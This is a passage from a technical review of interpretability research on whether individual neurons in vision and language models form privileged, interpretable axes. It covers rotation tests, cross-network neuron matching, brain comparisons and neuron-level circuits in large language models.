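If the marked area covers 1,000 pixels, lamps cover 2,000, and the two overlap in 300, the score for "lamp" is 300/2,700, or 0.11. A neuron counts as a detector for its highest-scoring concept if that score is above 0.04. This threshold is low, since two areas of equal size pass it if they share about 8% of their pixels. But when people checked the labels for interpretable neurons in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, they accepted 71%, compared with 91% of labels written by other people.

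Bau and colleagues applied the score to the 256 neurons in that layer, in an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, and counted how many different concepts had a detector. After a random rotation Q, the count was 80% lower. They also rotated the layer gradually, using Q^α with α between 0 and 1, and the count fell as the rotation grew. The rotated layer was just as useful for classifying images, because rotating it back gives exactly the original output.

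Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) repeated the full rotation ten times on two more AlexNets in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer version of the work. One network was trained on scenes and the other on ImageNet, a collection of photographs of objects, and the count fell in both. They also retrained the later layers on rotated activations, with almost no loss of accuracy.

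The number of detectors also varied with the network's design. When Zhou and colleagues tripled the number of neurons in the last convolutional layer of a modified AlexNet, from 256 to 768, many more concepts had a detector, although accuracy hardly changed. Superposition and recursive generalization both predict this increase. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's activations during training, greatly reduced the number of detectors, but accuracy was slightly higher. Zhou and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation makes it easier for training to rotate the axes.

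### Why the two teams disagreed

The choice of network can't explain much of the disagreement, because both teams studied AlexNet and the count fell even in the version trained on ImageNet. The teams may have studied different layers, but they differed more in what they measured.

Szegedy and colleagues looked at only the few images that activated each direction most strongly and judged them by eye. Bau and colleagues used a score computed over many more images, and that score also falls when a neuron fails to respond to examples of the concept. Zhou and colleagues found a rotated direction that looked like a consistent head detector in its top images but scored lower than a single neuron over the whole dataset.

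Szegedy and colleagues also didn't count how many different concepts the axes covered. Suppose a layer has one neuron for cats and one for cars, and a cat gives the activations (4, 0) while a car gives (0, 2). A rotation by 45 degrees turns these into (2.8, 2.8) and (−1.4, 1.4), so cats now have the highest value on both axes. Someone who looked only at the top images would find two meaningful axes both before and after the rotation, even though the number of concepts had fallen from two to one.

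A weakness of the rotation test is that its result depends partly on the neurons' scales, which are arbitrary for ReLU neurons. In the example, cats dominate both rotated axes only because the cat neuron has larger activations. If we triple the car neuron's activations, a car gives (0, 6), which the rotation turns into (−4.2, 4.2). Cars then have the highest value on the second axis, and the top images again cover two concepts. Bau and colleagues rotated the activations directly, so unequal scales may account for part of the 80% fall. Giving every neuron the same variance before the rotation would test this.

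The fixed list of concepts is probably less of a problem, because neither neurons nor rotated axes count if they detect something outside the list. The list could explain the fall only if rotated axes were more likely than neurons to detect unlisted concepts.

### Directions whose meaning changes with the dataset

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) gives another reason to distrust top examples. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues studied BERT, a language model that represents each sentence as a vector of 768 numbers. They collected about 625,000 sentences from four sources and looked at the ten from each source with the highest value on a given axis.

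On axis 221, the top sentences from Quora, a question site, asked about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia passages described events on particular dates, and those from novels described people taking out documents, business cards or a walkie-talkie. Anyone who used only one source would have found a convincing meaning for the axis that the other sources contradicted. On average, each axis examined had 2.5 different patterns across the four sources.

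They then compared these axes with random directions and with sentences chosen at random. Two people judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it was a random set.

| How the researchers chose the ten sentences | Number of sets | Both people found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Highest values on one axis | 25 | 80% |
| Highest values along a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| At random | 29 | 14% |

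The top sentences therefore do have something in common, but this is just as true for a random direction. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that the study gives no confidence intervals. With samples this small, the margin of error on the difference between axes and random directions is about 20 percentage points, so the study could have missed a moderate advantage for the axes.

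Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest three causes. The four sources occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, so the most extreme sentences in a given direction differ from source to source. Sentences with similar vectors also tend to have similar content, so the extreme sentences from one source often resemble one another even if the direction represents nothing. Finally, some annotators see patterns more readily than others. One reported 1.6 patterns per set and another 0.56.

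Some directions were not illusions. For 1.9% of the pairs of an axis and a common word, the word became steadily more or less frequent along the axis in all four sources. Chance alone would produce such a trend in 1.7% of pairs in a single source, and almost never in four independent sources. But Bolukbasi and colleagues report this only for BERT's own axes, so it doesn't show that those axes are easier to interpret than random directions.

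The result is also weak evidence about MLP neurons. The vectors came from BERT's residual stream, which has no privileged basis as Elhage and colleagues define it, so it is unsurprising that its axes were about as interpretable as random directions.

de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, avoided top examples by starting from known features. These included whether a sentence is grammatical and how pleasant people find a word. For each feature, the researchers found the axis that correlated with it most strongly on one set of examples, then measured the correlation on another. They did this for 12 language models, before and after random rotations.

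Random rotation lowered the average correlation in all five groups of features, which covered word forms, syntax, categories of words, sensory associations and emotion. But the original axes did worse than the best rotation the researchers found by gradient descent. They therefore call the axes "partially canonical". The advantage over random axes can be small. When the researchers replaced the features with brain scans of people reading sentences, rotation lowered the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another.

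These axes are coordinates of each layer's hidden state, usually the residual stream in a transformer, so the optimiser may cause their advantage. Unequal scales also matter more here than in AlexNet. If researchers don't rescale the coordinates first, the few extreme ones can dominate every rotated axis and hide the features there.

### Comparisons with learned directions

Even if neurons are clearer than random directions, researchers may find other directions that are clearer still. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) looked for such directions in an early, 256-neuron layer of the image classifier ResNet50. They scored each direction by the average similarity of the five images that activated it most, measured with a second network.

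They then grouped the layer's activation vectors into clusters with K-means and used the centre of each cluster as a direction. These directions scored highest, followed by directions from a sparse autoencoder and then the neurons. Adding two neurons together usually lowered the score, but for many pairs the sum was clearer than either neuron alone.

However, the comparison is biased towards clusters. K-means groups images with similar activations, and such images often look alike, so a cluster's top images are likely to score well whether or not the network uses the cluster's direction. Local similarity misled people interpreting BERT in a similar way. Klindt and colleagues partly addressed the problem by also testing images with moderate activations, and the clusters still did better than the neurons.

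But Klindt and colleagues found a similar gap in an untrained network, so the gap alone isn't evidence that training stored concepts away from the neuron axes. Training did change which image properties best predicted the responses. Before training it was mainly colour, and afterwards it was more often object category. They didn't score random directions, so their results don't show whether the neurons were easier to interpret than those.

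The score is only a rough guide to human judgement. Klindt and colleagues checked their similarity measure against an experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues, in which people saw the images that activated a neuron most and least, then guessed which of two new images also activated it strongly. The measure predicted people's choices with an accuracy of at most 0.71 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) in the early layers, and it did worse in later ones.

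People can also succeed at this task without understanding the neuron. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) gives an example where the least activating images make it obvious that the neuron doesn't detect corn. If one of the two new images shows corn, people can choose the other without knowing what the neuron does detect. A control experiment in the paper replaces the most activating images with uninformative ones. If people still do better than 50%, they must be using other clues.

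Which directions appear clearest could depend on the score used. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) evaluated sparse autoencoders on three image datasets. They adapted OpenAI's method for explaining neurons so that it works on images, and checked the resulting score in a user study. The usual measures of interpretability did not correlate with this score or with one another.

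Still, the choice of axes can greatly affect how easily people interpret them. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) describes a 2012 experiment by Murphy and colleagues on word vectors. Axes from a method that requires sparse, nonnegative values reached 92% precision in a test of interpretability, compared with 46% for axes from singular value decomposition. Both sets of axes predicted human behaviour and brain scans about equally well. The experiment didn't test rotation, because the two methods don't produce rotations of the same vectors, but its results fit the finding by Bau and colleagues that axes can be much harder to interpret without being less useful.

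### What a sound comparison needs

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis of the time found "brain activity" related to the people's emotions. The paper argues that interpretability researchers should run their whole analysis on systems that lack the thing they claim to have found. Different baselines answer different questions:

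- Random rotations test whether the choice of axes matters.
- Random weights test whether the result depends on training.
- Shuffled labels test whether the method finds a match even when there is nothing to find.
- Partly trained networks show when in training the result appears.

If T is the score for the real network and a researcher creates B random versions, the probability of doing this well by chance is estimated as

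p = (1 + number of random versions that score at least T) / (B + 1).

With 20 random versions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just below the usual cutoff of 0.05. With the ten rotations Zhou and colleagues used, the smallest is 1/11, or about 0.09, although a fall as large as 80% is unlikely to be chance.

The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion. In one experiment in the *Dead Salmons* paper, simple classifiers using the activations of any layer of BERT told positive film reviews from negative ones far better than random guessing. But no layer did significantly better than classifiers trained on 100 copies of BERT with random weights.

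The earlier studies each used only some of these baselines:

| Study | Random directions | Untrained or partly trained network | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Szegedy and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Bau and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues | Yes | Yes, but without rotation | No |
| Bolukbasi and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes |
| Klindt and colleagues | No | Yes | No |

Zhou and colleagues counted detectors at different stages of training. Detectors for objects and their parts began to appear after about 10,000 updates, so training produces them. But they didn't rotate the layer at each stage, so the counts don't show when its neurons become easier to interpret than random directions.

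## Whether networks need their axes, and whether different networks share them

Two further tests don't require anyone to judge how interpretable an axis is. Researchers can rotate a layer of a trained network and see whether the rest of the network can adjust to the change through further training. They can also train several networks from different random starting weights and check whether the same neurons appear in each. If they do, chance in training can't be the whole explanation.

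### Retraining around a rotated layer

Godfrey and colleagues ran the first test on one layer at a time. Brown and colleagues extended it to successive layers of a small convolutional network that classified CIFAR-10 photographs with 92% accuracy. They rotated and froze the first layer, retrained the rest, then did the same with the second layer, and so on through the network.

Retraining couldn't undo the rotations. The error rose significantly, and rotating more layers raised it further. It was about as high as with the same layers frozen at random weights. Rotating a single layer also did more damage the deeper the layer was.

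The match with random weights makes sense because each rotated filter is a weighted sum of all the filters in its layer. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) shows the effect on the 64 filters in AlexNet's first layer. Many of the original filters detect edges, but hardly any trace of edge detection remains after a random rotation.

Zhou and colleagues' retrained AlexNets lost almost no accuracy, but the rotation came after ReLU, where the next layer can undo it. Brown and colleagues rotated the layer before ReLU.

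The experiment also changed the axes of a network that had already learned to use them. Networks can do well with other axes if they train with them from the start, as the transformers with a rotated residual stream did.

### Matching neurons across training runs

Brown and colleagues then asked whether two networks with different random starting weights learn the same neurons. Because the order of neurons is arbitrary, they searched for the one-to-one pairing that gives the highest total covariance between paired neurons, and called the result the permutation correlation. A value near 1 would mean the networks have the same neurons in a different order.

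Suppose each network has two neurons, with these correlations between them:

| | Neuron B1 | Neuron B2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron A1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Neuron A2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Pairing A1 with B1 and A2 with B2 gives an average of 0.5. The other pairing gives 0.75, so the score is 0.75, even though A2 matches B2 better than B1.

Earlier studies gave some reason to expect high scores in wide networks. If we reorder one network's neurons to match another's and average the two sets of weights, the averaged network usually makes more errors than either original. The studies found that this increase in error shrinks as networks get wider, and on CIFAR-10 it falls below 2 percentage points. This could mean that wide networks learn nearly the same neurons.

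Brown and colleagues widened a standard image classifier, ResNet20, up to 32 times and found that the permutation correlation stayed almost constant. The averaging penalty shrank with width even when they didn't reorder the neurons. Averaging a trained network with a random one also did less harm in wide networks. Wide networks are apparently more robust to noise in their weights, so they still work after being averaged with a network that has different neurons.

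More surprisingly, pairs of trained networks had a lower permutation correlation than pairs of untrained ones at every width except the narrowest. Brown and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that networks converge on the same neurons. One possible reason is that untrained neurons mostly respond to broad properties of an image, such as its brightness, so almost any neuron closely matches one in the other network. Training could make neurons respond to more specific properties, and so make them harder to match.

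Networks matched much better when they shared their first few layers. Brown and colleagues trained one network, copied its early blocks into a second, froze them, and trained the rest of the second network from new random weights. Sharing two blocks was enough to raise the permutation correlation significantly, both in a ConvNeXt trained on CIFAR-10 and in an image transformer trained on ImageNet. They also joined the early layers of one network to the later layers of the other without reordering any neurons, and the combined network made fewer errors when the two networks shared blocks than when they didn't.

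The experiment shows that much of the difference between two networks' later neurons comes from differences in their early layers. Both designs have residual connections, so the early blocks might fix the meaning of coordinates that later blocks reuse. The results were similar in ResNet-20 whether or not the network applied an activation function directly to its residual stream, which suggests that the consistency of the axes doesn't depend on a purely linear stream.

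### A metric that compares networks of different sizes

Khosla and Williams reached a more favourable conclusion about shared axes with a very similar measure. One-to-one pairing works only if two layers have the same number of neurons, so they allowed a neuron to divide its match among several partners. If rᵢⱼ is the correlation between neuron i in one network and neuron j in the other, their score is the largest possible value of

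sum of Pᵢⱼ rᵢⱼ over all i and j,

where Pᵢⱼ is the weight given to that match. The weights can't be negative. Each neuron in the first network has a total weight of 1/N₁, and each neuron in the second has a total of 1/N₂, where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of neurons. When the layers are equally wide, the best solution is an ordinary one-to-one pairing, and the score is the average correlation between partners.

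The equal totals stop a wide network from looking similar to every other network. Suppose network X has only a fur neuron, Y has only a grass neuron, Z has both, and fur and grass are uncorrelated. If each neuron in X and Y were matched only to its most similar neuron in Z, Z would match both networks perfectly, although X and Y have nothing in common. The soft matching score instead splits the weight of X's neuron equally between Z's two neurons, so the score for X and Z is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.

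Khosla and Williams used the score to compare convolutional networks while gradually rotating the axes of one of them. For example, if both networks have a fur neuron and a grass neuron, the score is 1 before the rotation. At 45 degrees, each rotated axis has a correlation of 0.71 with either neuron, so the score falls to 0.71. If the networks had learned the same information along arbitrary axes, a random rotation would make no difference on average.

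The score fell steadily as the rotation grew, in both early and late layers. This happened when comparing two ResNet20 networks with different random starts, a ResNet20 with a VGG16 (a different design), and networks trained on CIFAR-10 with networks trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 object classes instead of 10. So the neurons matched better than randomly chosen axes would, even between networks with different designs or training images.

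### Why both results can hold

The two studies compare trained networks against different baselines. Suppose a pair of trained networks scores 0.5 in its own axes and 0.4 after a rotation, while an untrained pair scores 0.6. The trained pair would match better in its own axes than after a rotation, as Khosla and Williams found, but less well than the untrained pair, as Brown and colleagues found. Neither study shows that trained networks have nearly identical neurons.

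Part of the fall that Khosla and Williams measured could also come from a general response that neurons share. Suppose both neurons in each of two networks respond only to brightness, s, so that neither has a distinctive role and each layer's activations are (s, s). The score is 1. Rotating one layer by 45 degrees gives (0, 1.41s), and the score falls to 0.5 because the first coordinate is now always 0. ReLU activations are never negative, so neurons in real layers may well share a response of this kind.

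The matching rule that de Varda and colleagues used for linguistic features avoids this problem when they apply it to the units of a second model, because the rule can match several units to the same axis. In the brightness example, it would match both neurons to the second rotated axis, and the score would stay at 1.

They compared Pythia-160M with the other language models in their study, using 627 sentences. The average correlation was 0.27 with the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference is small, but rotation lowered the correlation in all 12 pairs. Two copies of Pythia-160M with different random starts had the highest correlation of any pair, 0.30, and rotation lowered it by a similar amount. Sharing an architecture therefore made the models more alike overall, but it didn't make the match depend much more on their axes.

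de Varda and colleagues also combined the two baselines by measuring the effect of rotation throughout training. They used pairs of Pythia models in five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Before training, the models' own axes beat rotated ones by an average of 0.003, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. By the end of training the advantage was 0.014, and most of the increase came after the first 30,000 of 143,000 updates. Training therefore makes these models share axes to a slight extent, whatever happens to their overall similarity.

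To explain this, de Varda and colleagues suggest that Adam may cause some coordinates of the residual stream to receive most of their input from a few MLP neurons. Those coordinates would then respond much as those neurons do. If different models learn similar MLP neurons, their residual streams would also have similar coordinates. The researchers haven't tested this explanation.

### Why a hard task might force networks to agree

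The activation function gives one reason to expect different networks to share neurons. Suppose that, at each of two adjacent layers, a matrix and some offsets convert one ReLU network's weighted sums into another's without losing information. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove that the individual neurons in the earlier layer must then match, up to scale, as long as the networks use them. A network uses a neuron if some inputs push the neuron's sum above zero and others push it below, and if its output affects the next layer.

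Like Rolnick and Kording's method, the proof relies on the bends where ReLU neurons switch on. A linear conversion that loses no information can't remove a bend, so the second network must bend at the same inputs. Only a neuron whose sum crosses zero at those inputs can produce the bend, and its sum must be a multiple of the first neuron's.

This is a stronger claim than the one that follows from Sussmann's theorem, in which two networks had to compute the same function. It also gives a measure of how much the task itself forces networks to agree. If any network of a given design needs at least m used neurons in a layer to do the task well enough, and the layer has d neurons, then the share of matching neurons is at least

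m / d.

If the task needs 80 neurons, at least 80% must match in a layer of 100, but only at least 8% in a layer of 1,000. A second set of theorems shows that, for the smallest networks on hard enough tasks, linear agreement at the last layer implies linear agreement at every earlier layer.

The theorems are hard to apply to the networks in Brown and colleagues' study, which were far wider than their task required and may not have agreed linearly. Yamins and Nayebi do prove versions for approximate agreement. But like Sussmann's theorem, these results also cover neurons without recognisable meanings.

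### Neurons that recur in language models

A few neurons can match almost perfectly across networks without raising the average correlation much. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues looked for such neurons in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), using the MLP layers of five models that differed only in random seed. For every neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each of the others whose activations correlated with it most strongly over 100 million tokens. They then repeated the search after multiplying each layer's activations by a random matrix that approximates a rotation. They called a neuron universal if its best correlation, averaged over the other models, was more than 0.5 higher with real neurons than with the randomly mixed ones.

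Only 1,253 of GPT-2 Medium's 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed. The share was similar in Pythia-160M and 4.2% in GPT-2 Small.

In these models, the universal neurons usually had clear interpretations. One responded almost exactly when the previous token contained a comma, and another responded to medical text. The universal neurons' weighted sums were usually negative and occasionally very positive, so their activity looked sparse, as one would expect of neurons that detect something rare. The other neurons' sums typically had a kurtosis of about 3 across tokens, as a Gaussian distribution does.

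The remaining 96–99% of neurons may not be arbitrary. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled cutoff, and theirs is strict. If a randomly mixed axis already has a correlation of 0.55 with a neuron, even an identical neuron in the other model can exceed that by only 0.45, which is below the cutoff.

Networks may also divide the same concept differently. Suppose one model has a single neuron for commas and another has four, each for commas in a different kind of text. If commas are rare and the four kinds are equally common, the single neuron's correlation with each of the four is only about 0.5, so it fails the test even though both models have neurons for commas. Cammarata's account of coarse and fine concepts would predict this kind of difference. Another possible explanation is superposition, where the models share directions but place them differently relative to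 their neurons. For example, Bricken and colleagues' Arabic feature recurred in a second model, although no single neuron matched it in the first.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) followed five GPT-2 Small models through training, using a similar test on 5 million tokens. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.7% after 100,000 updates to 5.7% after 300,000. Changing the cutoff had a much larger effect, so the exact percentage means little. At 300,000 updates, 11.3% of neurons passed with a cutoff of 0.4 and 2.4% with a cutoff of 0.6. Universal neurons do seem fairly stable once they form, since more than 80% of those found at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, and more than 90% in the last two layers.

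### Comparisons with brains

If brains had the same axes, the details of how people train artificial networks would be a less likely explanation for them. *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that axes are consistent between individuals, between artificial networks with different designs and training goals, and between brains and networks that process the same sense. De Varda and colleagues, who include Khosla, report that the axes in vision networks and sensory brain areas are much closer to the best possible rotation than those in language models.

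Comparing single units can reveal differences that rotation-invariant methods miss. Khosla and Williams compared four image classifiers with brain scans of four people who had each viewed 1,000 photographs. When they predicted brain activity from weighted sums of a network's units, all four classifiers performed about equally well, and the classifiers fitted three visual pathways similarly. With soft matching, which compares single units, all the classifiers fitted the pathway associated with object recognition best, and convolutional networks fitted it better than transformers did.

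However, the units in a brain scan are voxels, small blocks of tissue that each contain many cells. Recordings from individual cells provide a more direct test. Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal neurons*, used recordings of 159 cells in a face-processing area of macaques that viewed 1,100 photographs of faces, and trained β-VAEs on the same photographs. Single latent values in these networks came to represent recognisable properties such as age, hairstyle and smiling.

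Single latent values also predicted the activity of single cells. One cell tracked hair thickness, and another responded to smiles. Higgins and colleagues scored how far one latent value could account for each cell's responses. This score did not differ reliably from the score they got by matching a subset of the cells to the whole recorded group, but it fell significantly when they replaced the cells with artificial cells made from weighted sums of the real recordings. The replacement is close to a rotation test applied to the brain, and the result suggests that the cells' own axes matter.

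They could also reconstruct faces that the network had not been trained on. They estimated each of 12 latent values from the activity of its own matching cell, then passed the values to the decoder. Two other kinds of autoencoder needed twice as many cells and produced less recognisable faces.

The study supports the view that a system can represent faces with one property per cell. It is weaker evidence about ordinary networks, because their training doesn't favour such a code the way a β-VAE's training does. A standard face-recognition classifier matched the cells significantly less well. The cells also came from an area that specialises in faces, where a few properties may explain most of the activity.

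Other brain studies point to limits on what is shared. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity observed in artificial neural networks* measured how brain regions that prefer faces, bodies or places responded to 515 photographs. The median correlation between people, corrected for measurement noise, was at least 0.98 in all three regions. But the study concludes that selective units in artificial networks behave differently from these regions. Finding "face neurons" in both a network and a brain therefore doesn't show that the two respond to individual images in the same way.

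*Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* found that people's brains share many dimensions of activity, but most become visible only after researchers rotate each person's activity to fit the others'. Only the strongest dimensions appeared in the same places in different people. Some of the mismatch may come from imperfect alignment of the brain scans, but de Varda and colleagues similarly found that the best rotation did far better than the original axes.

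### Whether alignment improves performance

Networks might share axes because those axes help them do their tasks. In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) tested this by training 180 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with an extra loss term. The term rewarded a high soft matching score between one layer and the same layer of a reference network in some classifiers, and a low score in others. In every layer they tested, the networks trained to match the reference were more accurate, and the gap grew with depth.

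They interpret this as evidence that privileged axes improve performance when a network has an activation function. But the soft matching score depends on the information a layer represents as well as its axes. A network can lower its score by rotating its axes or by failing to represent something useful that the reference network represents. Losing that information would reduce accuracy even if the axes didn't matter. Comparing the two groups with each other also can't show whether matching the reference helped or avoiding it did harm. A cleaner experiment would penalise changes in the axes while keeping the distances between the layer's responses to different images fixed.

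Khosla and colleagues report results that fit the economical-coding view. In brains and convolutional networks, the privileged axes needed fewer active neurons and less downstream wiring than the alternatives, and they led to better generalisation under biologically realistic constraints.

De Varda and colleagues trained linear classifiers and regressions to read linguistic features from 12 language models. In every model, a few coordinates carried more of the weight with the model's own axes than after random rotations. They suggest this could reduce interference, since learning one feature would disturb fewer of the weights used for others, but they didn't test whether it does.

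Removing neurons is another way to find out which ones matter. When Nandan and colleagues set the universal neurons in GPT-2 to zero, the model's predictions changed substantially, especially if the neurons were in the first layer. They report that setting all the other neurons to zero had very little effect. That would mean the model barely needs about 94% of its MLP neurons, which is hard to believe without further tests.

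Weight size also confounds the comparison. Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons tend to have unusually large weights, so removing them could have a large effect whether or not other models share them. A fairer control would remove the same number of non-universal neurons with weights of similar size from the same layers.

A neuron does not have to be interpretable to be important. Khosla and Williams cite a 2018 study by Morcos and colleagues as evidence that networks also rely on hidden units with no apparent meaning.

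## What neurons do in large language models

A language model might need only a few neurons for each prediction but different ones each time. Nandan and colleagues couldn't have detected this in GPT-2, because they removed the same neurons for every input. In 2026, several teams looked for the neurons that particular predictions depend on, in models with up to 35 billion parameters, and tried to work out what those neurons contribute.

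### Tracing grammar through neurons

A circuit is the part of a network that performs a particular task. Researchers often build circuits out of sparse autoencoder features because they expect circuits of neurons to be too large to understand. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested this expectation on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The task was subject-verb agreement, in which the model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents".

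They measured this preference as m, the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the wrong one. To evaluate a circuit C, they set every unit outside it to its average activation over a dataset and computed

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where M is the whole model and ∅ is the model with every unit at its average. They also did the opposite, setting the circuit's own units to their averages and leaving the rest alone. The same formula then gives a score called completeness, which should be close to 0. Suppose m is 4 in the whole model and 0 with every unit at its average. If m is 3.8 when only the circuit works normally, and 0.2 when everything except the circuit does, faithfulness is 0.95 and completeness is 0.05.

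There are far too many possible circuits to test them all, so Arora and colleagues ranked the units by an estimate of their effect. For a unit with activation v(x) on "The parents" and v(x′) on "The parent", the estimate is

(v(x) − v(x′)) × (slope of m with respect to v).

They computed the slope with a method called RelP, which treats the model's nonlinear steps as if they were linear near the given input. RelP also halves the slope wherever the model multiplies two numbers, as gated neurons do. For example, the product of 2 and 3 is 6, but using the ordinary slope, each number would get a credit of 6, for a total of 12. Halving the slope gives each a credit of 3, so the total matches the product.

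On average across four kinds of sentence, circuits of about 200 neurons had near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, roughly matching circuits of sparse autoencoder features. This count treats the same neuron at two positions in a sentence as two units, yet it is still tiny for a model with more than 450,000 neurons.

Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse, partly because they used the coordinates of an MLP layer's output (the vector the layer adds to the residual stream) instead of the neurons' activations. A single active neuron changes almost all of those coordinates. Switching to the activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than autoencoder features with an older attribution method, but with RelP the circuits were about the same size.

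The result is specific to the dictionaries Arora and colleagues used, which other researchers had trained on the layers' outputs and other parts of the model, not on the neurons' activations. A better dictionary might need fewer units. The attention layers still work normally in this test, so 200 neurons are not enough to do the whole task. Agreement is also a narrow task. If the averages come from similar sentences, they already carry the information that a verb should come next, and the circuit only has to supply whether the subject is singular or plural.

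Arora and colleagues also traced a task that takes two steps of reasoning, using questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this question they found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier used learned features to find the same six groups in a different model.

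To check the groups' functions, the researchers multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. This could change the model's top answer for five of the six groups. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model still named a state capital, but of another state. A single neuron from the "capital" group could change the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions they tried. This is strong evidence that some neurons have recognisable functions, but the researchers selected these neurons for their descriptions, so it doesn't show how common such neurons are.

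### Looking for circuits in ordinary text

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched for small circuits without choosing the tasks first. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on 10 million passages, mostly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text. For each passage, they found the five neurons in each layer with the largest estimated effect on the next token. They grouped neurons that appeared together more often than expected from their individual frequencies, and tested the groups on another 10 million passages.

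A group passed the test on a passage if removing it changed the model's prediction substantially, but removing almost all the other neurons in the same layers did not. The researchers always kept a few neurons that matter for more than a fifth of all passages. They measured changes with KL divergence, which is 0 when the probabilities of the next token stay the same.

One group handles words that follow "an", which should begin with a vowel sound. It has six neurons spread across six layers, which contain 86,016 neurons in total. Removing the six gave a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping only these six and four of the always-important neurons gave a median divergence of 0.053.

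The six neurons are largely redundant. One of them alone restores most of the group's effect, but removing it while keeping the other five barely changes anything. A researcher who removed the neurons one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered.

But such groups explained only a minority of predictions. For 10.3% of the test passages, a group of at most 128 neurons accounted for the contribution of at least one layer, compared with 3% for randomly shuffled groups. For 3.3% of passages, a single group accounted for at least 12 layers. The method looks only at the last token of each passage and depends on which passages the researchers use to form the groups, so it may miss many circuits. Still, given the low coverage, we shouldn't assume that small groups of neurons explain the rest of the model as well as they explain its grammar.

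Shilov and colleagues suggest that models may give small groups of neurons to frequent tasks that need precise answers, because this reduces interference. They didn't test the idea, and their method also finds frequent behaviours more easily. The idea fits Elhage and colleagues' toy models, in which common and important features had their own neurons while rarer features shared neurons.

How researchers remove neurons can also change what they conclude. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that setting neurons to zero and replacing their activations with values from other inputs led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons. This can happen, for example, if a neuron has an activation of 5 on every input. Setting it to zero could do a lot of damage because later layers rely on that constant, while replacing it with its value on another input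 would change nothing. Both results would be correct, but only the replacement would show that the neuron carries no information about the input.

### How many neurons each token needs

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, over general text rather than one task. In each layer, a router selects which blocks of neurons, called experts, process each token. A shared expert processes every token.

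Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero for each token raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. This kept 320 of 4,096 neurons in each layer and left the shared expert unchanged.

A rise of 2.9% is small but not negligible. If the loss was originally 2 (measured with natural logarithms), it rose by 0.058, and the model's perplexity rose by about 6%. The average can also hide large failures, because a rise of 0.058 could mean that every prediction became slightly worse, or that 99% of predictions stayed the same while the loss on the other 1% rose by 5.8.

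inneratom-ai turned the measurement around by fixing the rise at 2.9% and finding how many neurons each model had to keep. The 23 open models had between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense, meaning that they use all their neurons for every token, and six were mixture-of-experts models.

In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so it needed about twenty times as many for each token.

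| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Reading through 286,000 neurons at one second each would take more than three days without a break. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to explain a prediction by listing its neurons. But the number of neurons doesn't show that individual neurons are hard to understand, and inneratom-ai would have to show that to refute Cammarata's estimate that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function.

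The fixed budget may exaggerate the increase somewhat, because it is stricter for larger models. They usually have a lower loss, so a 2.9% rise is a smaller absolute change. The loss can rise by 0.087 if it starts at 3, but by only 0.058 if it starts at 2.

Ranking neurons by activation may also overstate how many a model needs. Doubling a gated neuron's w_in and halving its w_out doubles the activation but leaves the neuron's contribution unchanged. So a neuron with a small activation and a large w_out may matter more than one with a large activation. Ranking neurons by the size of their contributions might preserve the model's predictions with fewer neurons.

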